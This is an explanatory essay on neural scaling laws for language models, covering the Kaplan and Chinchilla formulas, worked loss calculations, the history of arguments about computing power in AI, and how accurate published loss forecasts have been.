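# Why AI scaling laws have held, and what it means that intelligence can be manufactured

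## What is a scaling law, and what does it predict?

In machine learning, a scaling law is an equation that predicts a model's error from the model's size, the amount of training data and the computation used in training. Researchers obtain one by training many small models, measuring the error of each and fitting a curve to the results. They then extend the curve to predict the error of much larger models.

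*Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (Hestness, Narang and colleagues, 2017) measured such curves for machine translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition. The work was done at the Chinese company Baidu and used roughly fifty years of processor time. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020), written mostly by researchers at OpenAI, did the same for transformers, the type of neural network behind today's chatbots. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022), from DeepMind, fitted the equation that is now standard. It also explained that such an equation is useful because a lab can usually afford to train a very large model only once, so it needs to choose the right design beforehand.

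### Predicting the next token

A language model takes in text and outputs a probability for every token that might come next. A token is a word or a piece of a word. Kaplan and colleagues used a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, and their text averaged about 1.4 tokens per word. After "she filled the kettle and put it on the", a good model gives a high probability to "stove", a lower one to "table" and almost none to "parliament".

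The model calculates these probabilities using its parameters, which are millions or billions of adjustable numbers that start out random. To train the model, a program feeds it passages from a large collection of text, compares its probabilities with the tokens that came next, and works out whether slightly increasing or decreasing each parameter would have made the right tokens more probable. It shifts all the parameters a little in the better direction, then moves on to the next passages. Nobody has to label the text, because it already includes the token the model is trying to predict. A standard run in Kaplan and colleagues' experiments had 250,000 such corrections, each based on about half a million tokens. This stage is called pretraining. Companies add other kinds of training before they release a product, but the classic scaling laws describe only pretraining.

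Loss is the score that the corrections reduce. For a single token, it is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually appeared. A probability of one gives a loss of zero, one half gives 0.69, and one tenth gives 2.30. A model's loss is the average over many tokens, normally from text that the researchers held back from training so that memorising does not help. (Hoffmann and colleagues used the training text itself, which is equivalent as long as no passage is repeated.) A model that spread its probability evenly over all 50,257 tokens would have a loss of 10.8. A loss of 1.94 is equivalent to choosing among about seven equally likely tokens each time. Loss also depends on the text and how it is split into tokens, so losses from different labs are hard to compare.

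### Parameters, tokens and compute

The laws use three quantities: N, the number of parameters; D, the number of training tokens; and C, the compute, meaning the total number of arithmetic operations in training. Fixing two of them fixes the third. To process one token, the model uses each parameter in roughly one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2N operations. Working out the corrections takes about twice as many, another 4N. Each training token therefore costs about 6N operations, and the whole run costs

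C ≈ 6ND.

Hoffmann and colleagues compared this shortcut with a fuller count for six models with between 73 million and 6.8 billion parameters, and the two differed by at most about ten per cent. Their Chinchilla model had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, so its training took about 5.9 × 10^23 operations. A machine performing a million billion operations a second would need more than eighteen years to do that many.

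It is a little surprising that such a simple description is enough, because a transformer also has a depth, a width and many other settings. Kaplan and colleagues varied these while holding N fixed and found that, within wide limits, they hardly affected the loss. A network with 6 very wide layers came within 3 per cent of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers.

### A straight line that eventually bends

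In a power law, multiplying one quantity by a fixed factor always multiplies another by a fixed factor. In Kaplan and colleagues' law for model size, for example, the loss is proportional to 1/N^0.076 when data is plentiful, where N is the number of parameters. Every doubling of the parameters therefore multiplies the loss by about 0.95, whether the model grows from one million parameters to two million or from one billion to two billion.

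Taking logarithms of L = k/N^a gives

log L = log k − a log N,

which is the equation of a straight line with slope −a. On axes marked off in factors of ten, then, a power law is a straight line, and its exponent is the steepness of the line. That is what makes the graphs so tempting to extend with a ruler. It also makes the price of progress easy to overlook, since each step along the bottom axis is ten times as large as the one before. For compute, Kaplan and colleagues found an exponent of 0.050. At that rate, halving the loss takes about a million times more compute.

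No such line can continue for ever, because text is partly unpredictable. Even a well-read person cannot always name the next word of a novel. Kaplan and colleagues left this limit out of their law, though they noted that the loss would have to level off before it reached zero. Hestness and colleagues had already described the whole curve. With very little data, a model does no better than guessing, and the curve is nearly flat. With more data, the curve follows the power law and falls in a straight line. Eventually it levels off again as it approaches the irreducible loss, which no amount of scaling removes.

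On logarithmic axes, this floor gradually bends the line toward the horizontal. Far above the floor, the bend is too slight to notice, so a pure power law can fit well while models still perform poorly. If only one resource limits performance, subtracting the floor from every measurement straightens the line.

### The formula, with numbers

Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens, and fitted their losses with a formula that has the floor built in:

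L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

E is the irreducible loss, which even an ideal predictor of the text would have. A/N^a is the penalty for a limited number of parameters, because a transformer of size N falls short of the ideal predictor even after perfect training. B/D^b is the penalty for training on a limited sample of text, with a limited number of corrections. The team published the constants E = 1.69, A = 406.4, a = 0.34, B = 410.7 and b = 0.28.

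For a model of Chinchilla's size, N^0.34 is about 4,870, and 406.4 divided by 4,870 is 0.083. With 1.4 trillion tokens, D^0.28 is about 2,520, which makes the data penalty 0.163. Adding both to 1.69 gives a loss of about 1.94. The same arithmetic gives the following for larger runs.

| Parameters | Tokens | Compute (first row = 1) | Size penalty | Data penalty | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
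| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1 | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.94 |
| 700 billion | 1.4 trillion | 10 | 0.038 | 0.163 | 1.89 |
| 70 billion | 14 trillion | 10 | 0.083 | 0.086 | 1.86 |
| 700 billion | 14 trillion | 100 | 0.038 | 0.086 | 1.81 |
| 7 trillion | 140 trillion | 10,000 | 0.017 | 0.045 | 1.75 |

Increasing both parameters and tokens tenfold takes a hundred times the compute and lowers the loss from 1.94 to 1.81. That is a reduction of only about 6 per cent, but it roughly halves the loss's distance from the floor, from 0.25 to 0.12. Kaplan and colleagues thought this distance was the more meaningful measure, because even a small reduction in it might go with a large change in quality. The formula can't test that idea, since it predicts only the loss and not what models can do.

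Because the two penalties add, a lab that enlarges only the model soon gets little improvement for its money. With the data held at 1.4 trillion tokens, even a model with infinitely many parameters would have a loss of 1.85. Making both the model and the data ten times larger would lower the loss to 1.81. Dario Amodei, one of Kaplan's co-authors and now chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, compared scaling to a chemical reaction, which stops when any one reagent runs out, in a November 2024 interview (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Dario Amodei*).

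The formula's main use, according to *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026), is to divide a fixed budget by finding the N and D that give the lowest loss while 6ND stays constant. DeepMind's earlier model Gopher had 280 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, using about the same compute as Chinchilla. The formula predicts a loss of 1.99 for Gopher, so Chinchilla, which is smaller and trained on more text, should be better, and in DeepMind's tests it was. Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter then became a rule of thumb. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that the rule is optimal only for minimising training loss on a fixed training budget. A company that expects heavy use will often train a smaller model on far more text than the rule recommends, because a small model is cheaper to run.

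*Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) corrected the constants by refitting the formula to data recovered from the original graphs, which put the floor at about 1.82 instead of 1.69. The table is useful for seeing how the formula behaves, but its values aren't reliable to the second decimal place.

### Four different claims about scaling

People use the word "scaling" for at least four claims, and evidence for one of them regularly turns up in arguments for another.

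The narrowest claim is that, within one family of models and one body of text, the loss falls along a fitted curve of known shape as N, D and C grow. Calling this a "law" is generous, since Kaplan and colleagues admitted in 2020 that they had no solid theoretical understanding of any of their laws, and why the laws hold is still an open question. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) compare them to the laws of Kepler, Boyle and Ohm, which scientists also found in measurements well before they could explain them. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) argues that the exponents are not necessarily universal and that the form of the equation may itself be an artefact of the fitting. Amodei, who has a larger stake in the laws than most people, said on the Lex Fridman Podcast, "They're empirical regularities." He said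 he would bet on their continuing but was not certain of it.

An empirical regularity can still be a good scientific claim if evidence could refute it. *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?* (Rushing and Gomez-Lavin, 2024) calls this one the weak scaling hypothesis. It would be false if researchers kept adding compute and the loss stopped falling.

The scaling hypothesis, as usually understood, is much bolder. The writer Gwern gave the classic statement in *The Scaling Hypothesis* in 2020, shortly after OpenAI announced GPT-3. That model had 175 billion parameters, 117 times as many as its predecessor, and it could pick up new tasks from a few examples in its input, although nobody had designed it to. Gwern concluded that simple units and simple learning rules produce intelligence when they get enough varied experience, and that earlier systems had mostly been too small. This conclusion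 doesn't follow from an equation for loss. Someone could accept every point on Kaplan's graphs and still think that an excellent predictor of text would lack something essential to intelligence. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin discuss a related "strong" version, on which new abilities appear unexpectedly as the loss falls. They argue that nobody can refute it in its present form, because its supporters don't specify in advance which abilities will appear, or when.

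Claims about the pace of progress are different again, because they concern how ability changes over calendar time. In the same 2024 interview, Amodei said models had moved year by year from the level of a high-school student to that of an undergraduate and then toward a PhD. He also pointed to SWE-bench, a test of real software-engineering tasks, on which the best score had risen from about 3 per cent to 50 per cent in ten months. He extended such curves by eye, an exercise he called "totally unscientific", and projected AI beyond the level of a Nobel Prize winner by 2026 or 2027.

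The formula for L does not include time. How much models improve in a year depends on how fast companies buy chips, on algorithmic progress (improvements in method that reach the same result with less compute), and on what happens after pretraining, such as reinforcement learning, in which a model receives a reward for successful answers or actions. Yearly improvement could stall while the law still held, if the money ran out, or continue after the law failed, if better methods were found. Amodei's remark about empirical regularities was part of his answer to a question about when powerful AI would arrive, so he moved from dates to the loss curve within a few sentences, as most people who discuss the subject do.

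Investors want to know whether spending buys capability that somebody will pay for. The expectation that it does is older than the language models that made it famous. Hestness and colleagues opened their 2017 paper by noting a wide belief that larger training sets and models would "result in better products". In late 2024, Amodei put the leading companies at a scale of $1 billion, give or take a factor of three. He thought they might pass $10 billion in 2026 and expected ambitions to build $100 billion computing clusters by 2027.

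A scaling law covers only one link in that chain, the one from operations to loss. The number of operations a dollar buys depends on the price of chips and electricity. A lower loss means more useful work only if at least a mild form of the scaling hypothesis holds. Profit depends on what competitors charge. A company could hit its predicted loss to the second decimal and still lose money on the model because a rival had reached the same loss for less money.

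## Why did so few researchers expect scale to work?

In the 1970s most researchers in artificial intelligence thought their field lacked ideas. A few thought it lacked computing power, and the scaling hypothesis is a later version of their view. For decades they had little evidence, and what did build up came mostly from people working on smaller problems, such as whether a new network was worth three weeks of computer time.

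### An argument at Stanford in 1976

Hans Moravec, a graduate student at Stanford, was working on a vehicle that steered by television camera. In *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (1978), he wrote that his program took several minutes to process each picture, and that he often needed tens of pictures to tell whether a change had helped. If an idea made the program ten or a hundred times slower, he couldn't reasonably try it, however promising it looked.

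In *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE* (1976), Moravec estimated how far computers fell short of human vision. He assumed that human vision handles ten images of a million points every second and applies about a thousand simple operations, such as finding edges, to each, for a total of 10,000 whole-image operations a second. The PDP-10, the standard computer in AI laboratories, needed 160 seconds for one, so it was too slow by a factor of 1.6 million. In the 1978 version he also counted neurons (40 billion, each able to switch a thousand times a second) and again arrived at a factor of roughly a million. He compared the problem to building aircraft ("With enough power anything will fly") and thought the electronics industry could close the gap in ten years.

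John McCarthy, Moravec's adviser and one of the founders of AI, replied in *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976). He saw no guarantee that existing ideas would produce human-level intelligence even with a billion times the processing power, a thousand times more than Moravec was asking for. He believed that the computers of 1976 could reach human-level intelligence if somebody programmed them well enough, but he allowed that the shortest path "may well include" Moravec's millionfold increase.

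Moravec had written that brute-force solutions to most AI problems were already known and were merely impractical on the computers of the time. McCarthy called this "simply false", and his best objection used Moravec's own figures. By those figures, McCarthy noted, a PDP-10 could fully process a picture a thousand points square in 160,000 seconds, which is less than two days, and Moravec had already used several times that much computer time. If a brute-force solution to vision existed, Moravec could have demonstrated it on one picture, even if slowly.

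McCarthy was right on this point, and his figure of a billion was, if anything, too low. A PDP-10 ran about a million instructions a second, so a billion of them would have run about 10^15. Training GPT-3 would have taken them ten years at that speed, according to the figure Gwern gives in *The Scaling Hypothesis*. Nobody in 1976 could have known what program to run, either, since the transformer was four decades away. McCarthy's other belief, that existing computers were powerful enough, has held up much less well.

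Moravec estimated the brain's computing power again in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998). By then robot vision programs gave him a better basis for comparison. They needed about 100 instructions to detect one edge or movement. The retina makes about a million such detections ten times a second, so matching it would take a billion instructions a second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so he estimated that matching the whole brain would take 10^14 instructions a second. He predicted that machines costing about $1,000 would reach that speed in the 2020s. He reported that many long-established researchers scoffed at this and found a few centuries more believable.

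His earlier predicted dates had been badly wrong. In 1978 he expected a million dollars to buy human equivalence within ten years. In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), he recounted that his estimate of the computing power needed had risen a hundredfold since the 1970s, while his predicted date had slipped to about 2030. But his 1998 hardware forecast has held up well. Graphics cards that cost one or two thousand dollars now perform around 10^14 simple operations a second.

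One of these cards would still need nearly 190 years to train Chinchilla. Moravec had allowed for that too, expecting factories to do the learning once, on computers perhaps a thousand times more powerful, and copy the results into cheap machines. At that speed, training Chinchilla would take about ten weeks. But he did not foresee the method. In the *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998), he wrote that designs more specialised than neural networks seemed "much superior for robots".

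### Learning curves from Bell Labs to Baidu

Moravec estimated how much computing a brain does. Researchers couldn't use his estimates to predict how much a given program would improve with more data, computing or other resources. For that, they needed learning curves, which plot a system's error against the amount of training data.

At AT&T Bell Laboratories in 1993, Cortes, Jackel and colleagues, in *Learning Curves*, used them to save computer time. They had a new network for reading handwritten digits and a database of 60,000 examples, and training on all of it would take three weeks. They trained the network on no more than 12,000 examples and fitted

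error = a + b/l^α,

where l is the number of examples and a is the error that remains however many there are. Hoffmann and colleagues' formula treats data in the same way, floor included. From three measured points the curve predicted that, on the full database, the new network would make less than half as many errors as the old one. They ran the full training, and the result agreed well with the prediction. This was an extrapolation by a factor of five, on one task.

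Baidu's speech group replaced hand-built speech recognition software with a single neural network in its Deep Speech systems of 2014 and 2015. In *Deep Speech 2*, Amodei, Anubhai and colleagues (2015) trained a 68-million-parameter network on increasing amounts of English speech. The share of words it got wrong fell from 29.2 per cent with 120 hours of speech to 13.8 per cent with 1,200 and 8.5 per cent with 12,000. They described this as a power law, with errors falling about 40 per cent for every tenfold increase in data.

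The results fit a power law only roughly. The first tenfold increase in data cut the error by 53 per cent and the second by 39, whereas a strict power law would have made the cuts equal. This is probably because the network stayed the same size. Hestness and colleagues, also at Baidu, later tested speech models of several sizes and found that each levelled off as it ran out of capacity. A model with 1.7 million parameters levelled off at around 170 hours of audio, and one with 6 million at around 860. When they enlarged the model along with the data, the error halved with each tenfold increase in data.

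Their 2017 survey put speech beside four other tasks. The exponents below appear without their minus signs, and the last column follows from them.

| Task | Training data | Exponent | Cut in error from ten times the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translating German into English | up to 4.5 million sentence pairs | 0.128 | 26% |
| Predicting the next word | 0.1% to 40% of a billion-word collection | 0.066 | 14% |
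| Predicting the next character | 0.01% to 4% of the same collection | 0.094 | 19% |
| Classifying images | 1 to 800 images for each of 1,000 classes | 0.309 | 51% |
| Recognising speech | up to 11,940 hours | 0.299 | 50% |

Learning was much slower than most theoretical work had predicted, since that work expected exponents of 0.5 or 1. It was also very regular. Two quite different designs of word-predicting network had almost exactly the same exponent. A better design lowered the whole curve but didn't make it steeper, and the team found nothing that did.

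These curves showed how error changed with the amount of data. Two years later, *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales* (2019) described how much error would change with model size as an open question, and said that earlier studies gave no way to predict a particular model's performance. Kaplan and colleagues answered that question for transformers in January 2020.

When people speak of a decade of scaling laws, they are combining records of different lengths. As of December 2026, Baidu's speech measurement is eleven years old. The record relating a language model's loss to its training data began nine years ago with Hestness and colleagues, and the law linking loss to parameters, data and compute is not quite seven years old.

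### From "The Bitter Lesson" to GPT-3

In March 2019 Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, published a short essay called "The Bitter Lesson". Sutton found the same pattern in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. Researchers built their own understanding of the problem into their programs, and then general methods of search and learning, which could use ever cheaper computation, overtook those programs. The lesson was bitter because it left so little credit for human insight. Sutton advised researchers to work on the general methods.

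The essay is an argument from history, with no equation or forecast. The economist Robin Hanson had already identified the weakness of such arguments in a comment on Moravec's 1998 paper. Hanson wrote that progress had tracked hardware in chess, image analysis and speech, but that many AI researchers had avoided those fields precisely because they seemed limited by computing power. These researchers had chosen problems that seemed limited by how much information about the world a program had, and faster chess machines were no evidence about those problems.

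OpenAI announced GPT-3 in May 2020, four months after Kaplan and colleagues' paper, and its loss continued along the trend the paper had described. GPT-3 had also learned a great deal by predicting text, without anyone entering the knowledge by hand. More compute could therefore make up, at least in part, for a model's lack of knowledge.

Even Gwern, who soon became the best-known advocate of scaling, had thought that the gains from scale were beginning to shrink, judging by other large language models of the time, and that it might be hard to justify going beyond about 100 billion parameters. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters. Gwern was also struck by how little interest researchers took in it, and concluded that few organisations would change course, "much less kick off an 'arms race'", a forecast that proved wrong within about three years.

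Amodei had moved from Baidu to OpenAI by then. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, he recalled measuring the trends on models that cost $1,000 or $10,000 to train, and forecasting that they would hold for models costing $100 million, $1 billion or $10 billion. He said he could not overemphasise "how unlikely it seemed at the time". OpenAI's leaders broadly accepted the idea, he said, but many people inside and outside the company did not. His account presents him as having been right, and his company's value depends on it, but Gwern's surprise, recorded in 2020, supports his claim that it seemed unlikely.

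Samuel Albanie's account is useful because he changed his mind about scale. *Reflections on 2025* describes how he spent months at Oxford designing vision networks by hand, building in assumptions about how images work. In early 2021, a simple system beat his approach because it used vastly more compute in pretraining. He spent an afternoon walking round a park in shock, and was persuaded. He thinks engineers change their minds only when scale beats them in a field they know too well to be easily impressed. He also reports that colleagues who were publicly sceptical in 2023 and 2024 began quietly using language models for their own work in 2025. People who were persuaded are more likely to write such essays than people who weren't, so his experience may not be typical. But if he is right about how people change their minds, it helps explain why a graph published in 2017 had so little effect.

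### What the doubters had to go on

A model with many parameters can memorise its training examples, including their random noise, and then do badly on new ones. This is called overfitting, and for decades students learned to prevent it by keeping models small. The theory behind this advice measures the capacity of a family of models by its VC dimension, the largest number of examples that the family can sort into two groups in every possible way. When the training set is much larger than the capacity, the theory guarantees that a model will do about as well on new examples as on its training examples. For a network with more parameters than training examples, the guarantee is usually too weak to be useful.

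These bounds failed to guarantee that large models would work, which is easily mistaken for proof that they wouldn't. Specialists knew better, and Haussler (1996) acknowledged that the bounds sometimes fail to describe how learning curves behave. By 2017, as Hestness and colleagues noted, researchers commonly found it easier to use oversized models than to work out the right size. Overfitting was an even weaker objection to GPT-3, which was trained on only about half of its text collection and so had little chance to memorise by repetition. Gwern offered another reason why size might help. A network can store thousands of sums as a table, but not every sum that turns up in a large part of the internet. With enough examples, the most compact way to predict them all is to learn addition.

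Researchers had a better reason for doubt in the plateaus they kept seeing. When they added data to a model of fixed size, its performance leveled off, as it did for the small speech models. Even when Hestness and colleagues enlarged their models, results on the largest training sets fell short of the trend. They closed much of the gap by retuning the batch size (how many examples go into each correction) and the learning rate (how big the correction is). A group without the time or money to do this could reasonably have reported that scaling had stopped working.

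The supply of data was another limit. Somebody had to transcribe those 12,000 hours of speech, and a tenfold increase would have required 120,000. Language models don't need transcripts, but in 2017 they had the least encouraging exponents in the survey. A 14 per cent improvement for ten times the data doesn't look like a route to general intelligence. Hestness and colleagues concluded that language models would need "significantly more data" to improve much, and that finding a way to steepen the curve would bring immense gains.

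Researchers tended to favour better designs over more data and compute, which was often sensible at the prices of the time. Amodei and colleagues credited their deeper networks and new training techniques with cutting errors by more than 40 per cent compared with smaller baseline models, about as much as they got from ten times the data. A new design also makes a publishable paper and doesn't require paying people to transcribe speech. But a good design lowers the error curve once, while more data and compute can keep lowering the error as long as someone funds them, and this difference is visible only on a graph like Hestness and colleagues'.

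Few researchers could pay for large-scale computing. According to Moravec, the computers available to AI programs stayed at about a million instructions a second from 1960 to 1990, while computers in general became 100,000 times more powerful. Modest funding was split among more and more groups, so they bought cheaper machines instead of faster ones. GPT-3 cost about $5 million to train by the estimate Gwern used, far beyond a normal university grant. Most of the people who balked at spending that much didn't have the money, although Gwern mocked the field for being unwilling to spend more than a ten-thousandth of the cost of the Manhattan Project on one model. Judging by Amodei's $1,000 models, a university could have measured the trend but not followed it very far.

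### Did the sceptics hold AI back?

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said at Stanford in 2026 that researchers had held the field back by being too sure of what scaling could not do, according to The Decoder's *Sam Altman says a whole generation of researchers held AI back*. "A whole generation" is the outlet's paraphrase. Altman was answering critics such as Yann LeCun, who calls large language models a dead end. He suggested that some people tie their identity to a position and can't give it up when the data contradicts it.

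In 1998 Hanson asked Moravec whether he would endorse giving supercomputers to a few AI researchers and dismissing the rest, since his argument seemed to imply that this would speed up progress. Moravec replied by explaining why the field had so little computing power. A minor reason, he wrote, was that McCarthy and others had thought more of it unnecessary and had passed this attitude on to "generations of students". The major reason was that AI researchers had never had enough money for a supercomputer, even if they all pooled their funds. By Moravec's account, the two reasons had been connected twenty years earlier, when researchers kept quiet about the shortage of computing power partly because they feared funders would decide AI was impractical.

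Moravec also estimated what Hanson's scheme would achieve. He assumed that the cost of computing halves every year and that 1,000 researchers with ordinary computers would reach human-level AI in twenty years. If all but ten were dismissed and each of those ten were given a $10 million machine, they would have the necessary computing power in year fourteen. Dismissing 99 per cent of the field would therefore save only six years, and Moravec doubted that ten people could make all the discoveries in time. The calculation is crude, but it shows how much the timetable depended on the price of chips, which sceptical professors could not influence.

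Altman's charge is also hard to apply before about 2017, because until then the believers had only scattered measurements for language, and the sceptics' main claim, that the field lacked the right methods, was true. One of those measurements, a 2001 study cited by Hestness and colleagues, tested programs on choosing between easily confused words. The charge fits the next few years better. By mid-2020 anyone could read Hestness and colleagues, Kaplan and colleagues and the GPT-3 results, and check the curve at small scale for a few thousand dollars. Gwern complained at the time that AI researchers had no coherent account of why GPT-3 was possible and did not learn from their failed predictions. That criticism is fair to people who dismissed the curves without checking them, but less fair to those who accepted the curves and doubted that a lower loss would bring general intelligence. Altman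 himself partly conceded that doubt at Stanford, when he said that language models "seem much worse than people" on very long tasks requiring judgement.

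## How accurate have the predictions of loss been?

The 2020 paper by Kaplan and colleagues predicted that the loss would keep falling along the same line as models grew. That forecast has held up much better than the paper's advice on how to divide a larger budget between model size and data, which the leading labs followed for about two years.

### A good curve and bad advice

Kaplan and colleagues trained models ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, on 22 million to 23 billion tokens. They measured an exponent of 0.095 for data, in addition to those for model size and compute, and saw no bend at the upper end of any of the lines. They also found that the model size with the lowest loss for a given compute budget C grew as C^0.73, and wrote that "big models may be more important than big data." Under the C^0.73 rule, a lab with 100 times the compute should make its model 29 times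 as large and train it on only 3.5 times as much text.

GPT-3's loss stayed close to the predicted line with roughly 100 times more compute than the measured range covered. Labs also followed the advice, training GPT-3, Gopher and Jurassic-1 (178 billion parameters) on about 300 billion tokens each, and Megatron-Turing NLG (530 billion parameters) on 270 billion.

"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" already contained a sign that something was wrong. It recommended adding training data so slowly as compute grew that the loss predicted from compute would eventually drop below the lowest loss the data allowed. The researchers estimated that this would happen at about a trillion parameters, a trillion tokens and 9 × 10^23 operations, give or take a factor of ten, and concluded that their laws must break down by then. They guessed that a model of that size might have learned all the reliable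 information in text.

Labs have since used far more compute than that, with no published sign of a limit there. The two curves were predicted to meet because of the recipe's assumption about how tokens grow with compute. If tokens grow as the square root of compute, loss under the data law falls with an exponent of 0.095 × 0.5, or about 0.048. That is almost the same as the 0.050 measured for compute, so the curves no longer meet at any scale a lab could reach.

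### Three ways to find the best size

Hoffmann and colleagues used three methods to revisit the question of how to divide the compute budget. In the first, they trained models of 70 million to 10 billion parameters, each for four different lengths of time, and noted which model had the lowest loss for each amount of compute.

Next they fixed nine compute budgets, from 6 × 10^18 to 3 × 10^21 operations, and divided each between parameters and tokens in many ways. A model that is too small for its budget runs out of capacity, and one that is too large is trained on too little text. The losses for each budget therefore form a valley when plotted against model size, and the team took the size at the lowest point as the best. Finally, they fitted their formula for L to the final losses from both sets of runs and used it to calculate the best division.

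This is what each result implies for a lab whose compute grows 100-fold:

| | Exponent for model size | Growth in parameters | Growth in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues | 0.73 | 29 times | 3.5 times |
| Hoffmann and colleagues, best model at each level of compute | 0.50 | 10 times | 10 times |
| The same team, fixed budgets | 0.49 | 9.5 times | 10.5 times |
| The same team, fitted formula | 0.46 | 8.3 times | 12 times |

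For Gopher's compute budget, the methods gave a best size of 40 to 70 billion parameters, at most a quarter of Gopher's size. DeepMind trained Chinchilla with 70 billion. The team listed both models' results for 19 kinds of text from The Pile, a public collection used for testing, and Chinchilla's loss was 2 to 16 per cent lower than Gopher's on every one. Chinchilla also beat GPT-3 and Megatron-Turing NLG on most of the tasks the team tried.

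The team made this forecast before the run, for a budget about 190 times the largest in the valley experiment. But it predicted only which model would be better, and the comparison wasn't fully controlled. Chinchilla had a better optimiser (the procedure that turns errors into corrections) and a slightly different mix of text. Because it had trained on four times as much data, its training text was also more likely to include some of the test passages. A smaller trial was fairer. At 10^21 operations, the recommended size was 4.7 billion parameters under the 2020 advice and 2.9 billion under the new advice. The team trained a model close to each size, and the smaller one finished with the lower loss.

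The curve could be right even though the recipe for model size was wrong, because loss changes little when a model is somewhat larger or smaller than the best size. Kaplan and colleagues estimated that a model between 0.6 and 2.2 times the best size needs at most about 20 per cent more compute to reach the same loss. A mistake about the best size wastes a lot of compute only when labs extend the rule over several factors of ten.

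### Why the two teams disagreed

Hoffmann and colleagues partly blamed the learning rate. Labs normally lower it gradually during training, so that the last updates to the model are small. The 2020 team had used the same schedule for every model, regardless of how long it trained. Partway through a run, the loss was higher than it would have been on a schedule that ended at that point, so training on less text looked less effective than it was. Hoffmann and colleagues also noticed that the line relating compute to loss bends slightly, so small models give a different slope from large ones. Many of the 2020 models had fewer than 100 million parameters, while most of theirs had more than 500 million.

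Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, tested the explanations for why the 2020 result differed from Chinchilla's. They reproduced the 2020 result on two text datasets and corrected its suspected faults. Carefully lowering the learning rate turned out not to be essential. Three other corrections brought the result into excellent agreement with Chinchilla's.

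One of them concerned how parameters were counted. Kaplan and colleagues left out those that connect the network to its vocabulary, because the trends looked cleaner without them. By their formula, a model with two layers and a width of 128 has about 390,000 parameters, but its vocabulary table has another 6.4 million. In their 1.5-billion-parameter model, the table adds only about 5 per cent. Because the count covers a larger share of bigger models, the counted size rises faster than the real size, which exaggerates how quickly the best model should grow. *(Mis)Fitting* (Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer, 2025), a survey of 51 papers on scaling, reports that *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) also found this to be a major cause.

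Another fault was the length of the warm-up, the opening stretch of training when the learning rate rises from zero. In the 2020 experiments it lasted 3,000 weight updates, or about 1.6 billion tokens at the standard batch size. At Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, a 50-million-parameter model should finish training after a billion tokens, before the warm-up is over. The remaining fix was to tune the optimiser separately for models of different sizes. These faults mainly distorted the results for the smallest models, although the advice was meant for the largest ones.

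### An error in the published formula

The formula published with Chinchilla implied that a model of Chinchilla's size should be trained on about 70 tokens per parameter, but the team had used 20, which its other two methods supported. Besiroglu and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI refitted the formula to about 240 of the training runs, whose data they reconstructed from the positions and colours of the dots in a published graph.

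"Chinchilla Scaling: A Replication Attempt" found two mistakes in the Chinchilla paper. The paper had rounded the data exponent from 0.2849 to 0.28, which raises the data penalty by about 13 per cent at 100 billion tokens. The fitting program had also averaged the errors over the runs instead of adding them up, which made the numbers so small that the program stopped before reaching the best constants. The Chinchilla team confirmed this. Stopping early also explains why the team reported such a narrow range for the model-size exponent, 0.454 to 0.455, which would have taken about 600,000 training runs to establish.

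The corrected formula is

L = 1.82 + 482/N^0.348 + 2085/D^0.366,

and it recommends about 20 tokens per parameter. Its form fits the reconstructed runs well, apart from five in which large models saw hardly any text. Besiroglu and colleagues also cite later work that found, as Chinchilla's designers had, that parameters and tokens should grow at about the same rate, though one of these studies found that better data lowers the best ratio.

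The correction to the constants matters more the further someone extrapolates. For Chinchilla, the old constants give a loss of 1.94 and the corrected ones give 1.97. For a run with 10,000 times the compute, the old constants give 1.75 and the corrected ones give 1.85. The gap comes from the loss floor, which the team had to infer from models whose losses were still well above it.

### Forecasts made before the result

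Most published scaling laws describe runs that had already finished. Forecasts of a particular large run are much rarer, and the best known is OpenAI's forecast of GPT-4's final loss on a body of the company's own computer code that was not in the training data. According to the GPT-4 technical report, published in March 2023, OpenAI made the forecast shortly after training began, by fitting a power law with a floor to models trained with about a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. The finished model's loss fell on the fitted curve.

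OpenAI also forecast how often GPT-4 would solve the programming problems in a test called HumanEval, this time from models with about a thousandth of the compute. It set aside the 15 hardest problems, sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty and recorded its predictions before training ended. It published a graph for only one group, where the forecast was very close. OpenAI said its forecasts for the other groups were almost as accurate, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest problems. Outsiders can't check much of this, because the report gives compute only as a fraction of GPT-4's and does not disclose the model's size.

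Marin, an open project that releases its models and data, has made forecasts that are easier to check. In 2026 it trained a family of models called Delphi and used the smaller ones to predict the loss of the larger ones. The team registered its forecast in advance, according to Marin Community's *delphi-3e20-6.7Bparams-7Btokens*, the page for one of the models. The largest model had 25 billion parameters and was trained on 600 billion tokens, using 10^23 operations. Its final loss was within 0.2 per cent of the prediction, which used 300 times less compute than the training run.

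A small error in predicted loss can correspond to a large error in compute. By the corrected Chinchilla formula, a lab training at Chinchilla's scale needs roughly twice the compute to lower its loss by 1 per cent, and about 15 per cent more to lower it by 0.2 per cent. Delphi's forecast is still very good when its error is measured in compute.

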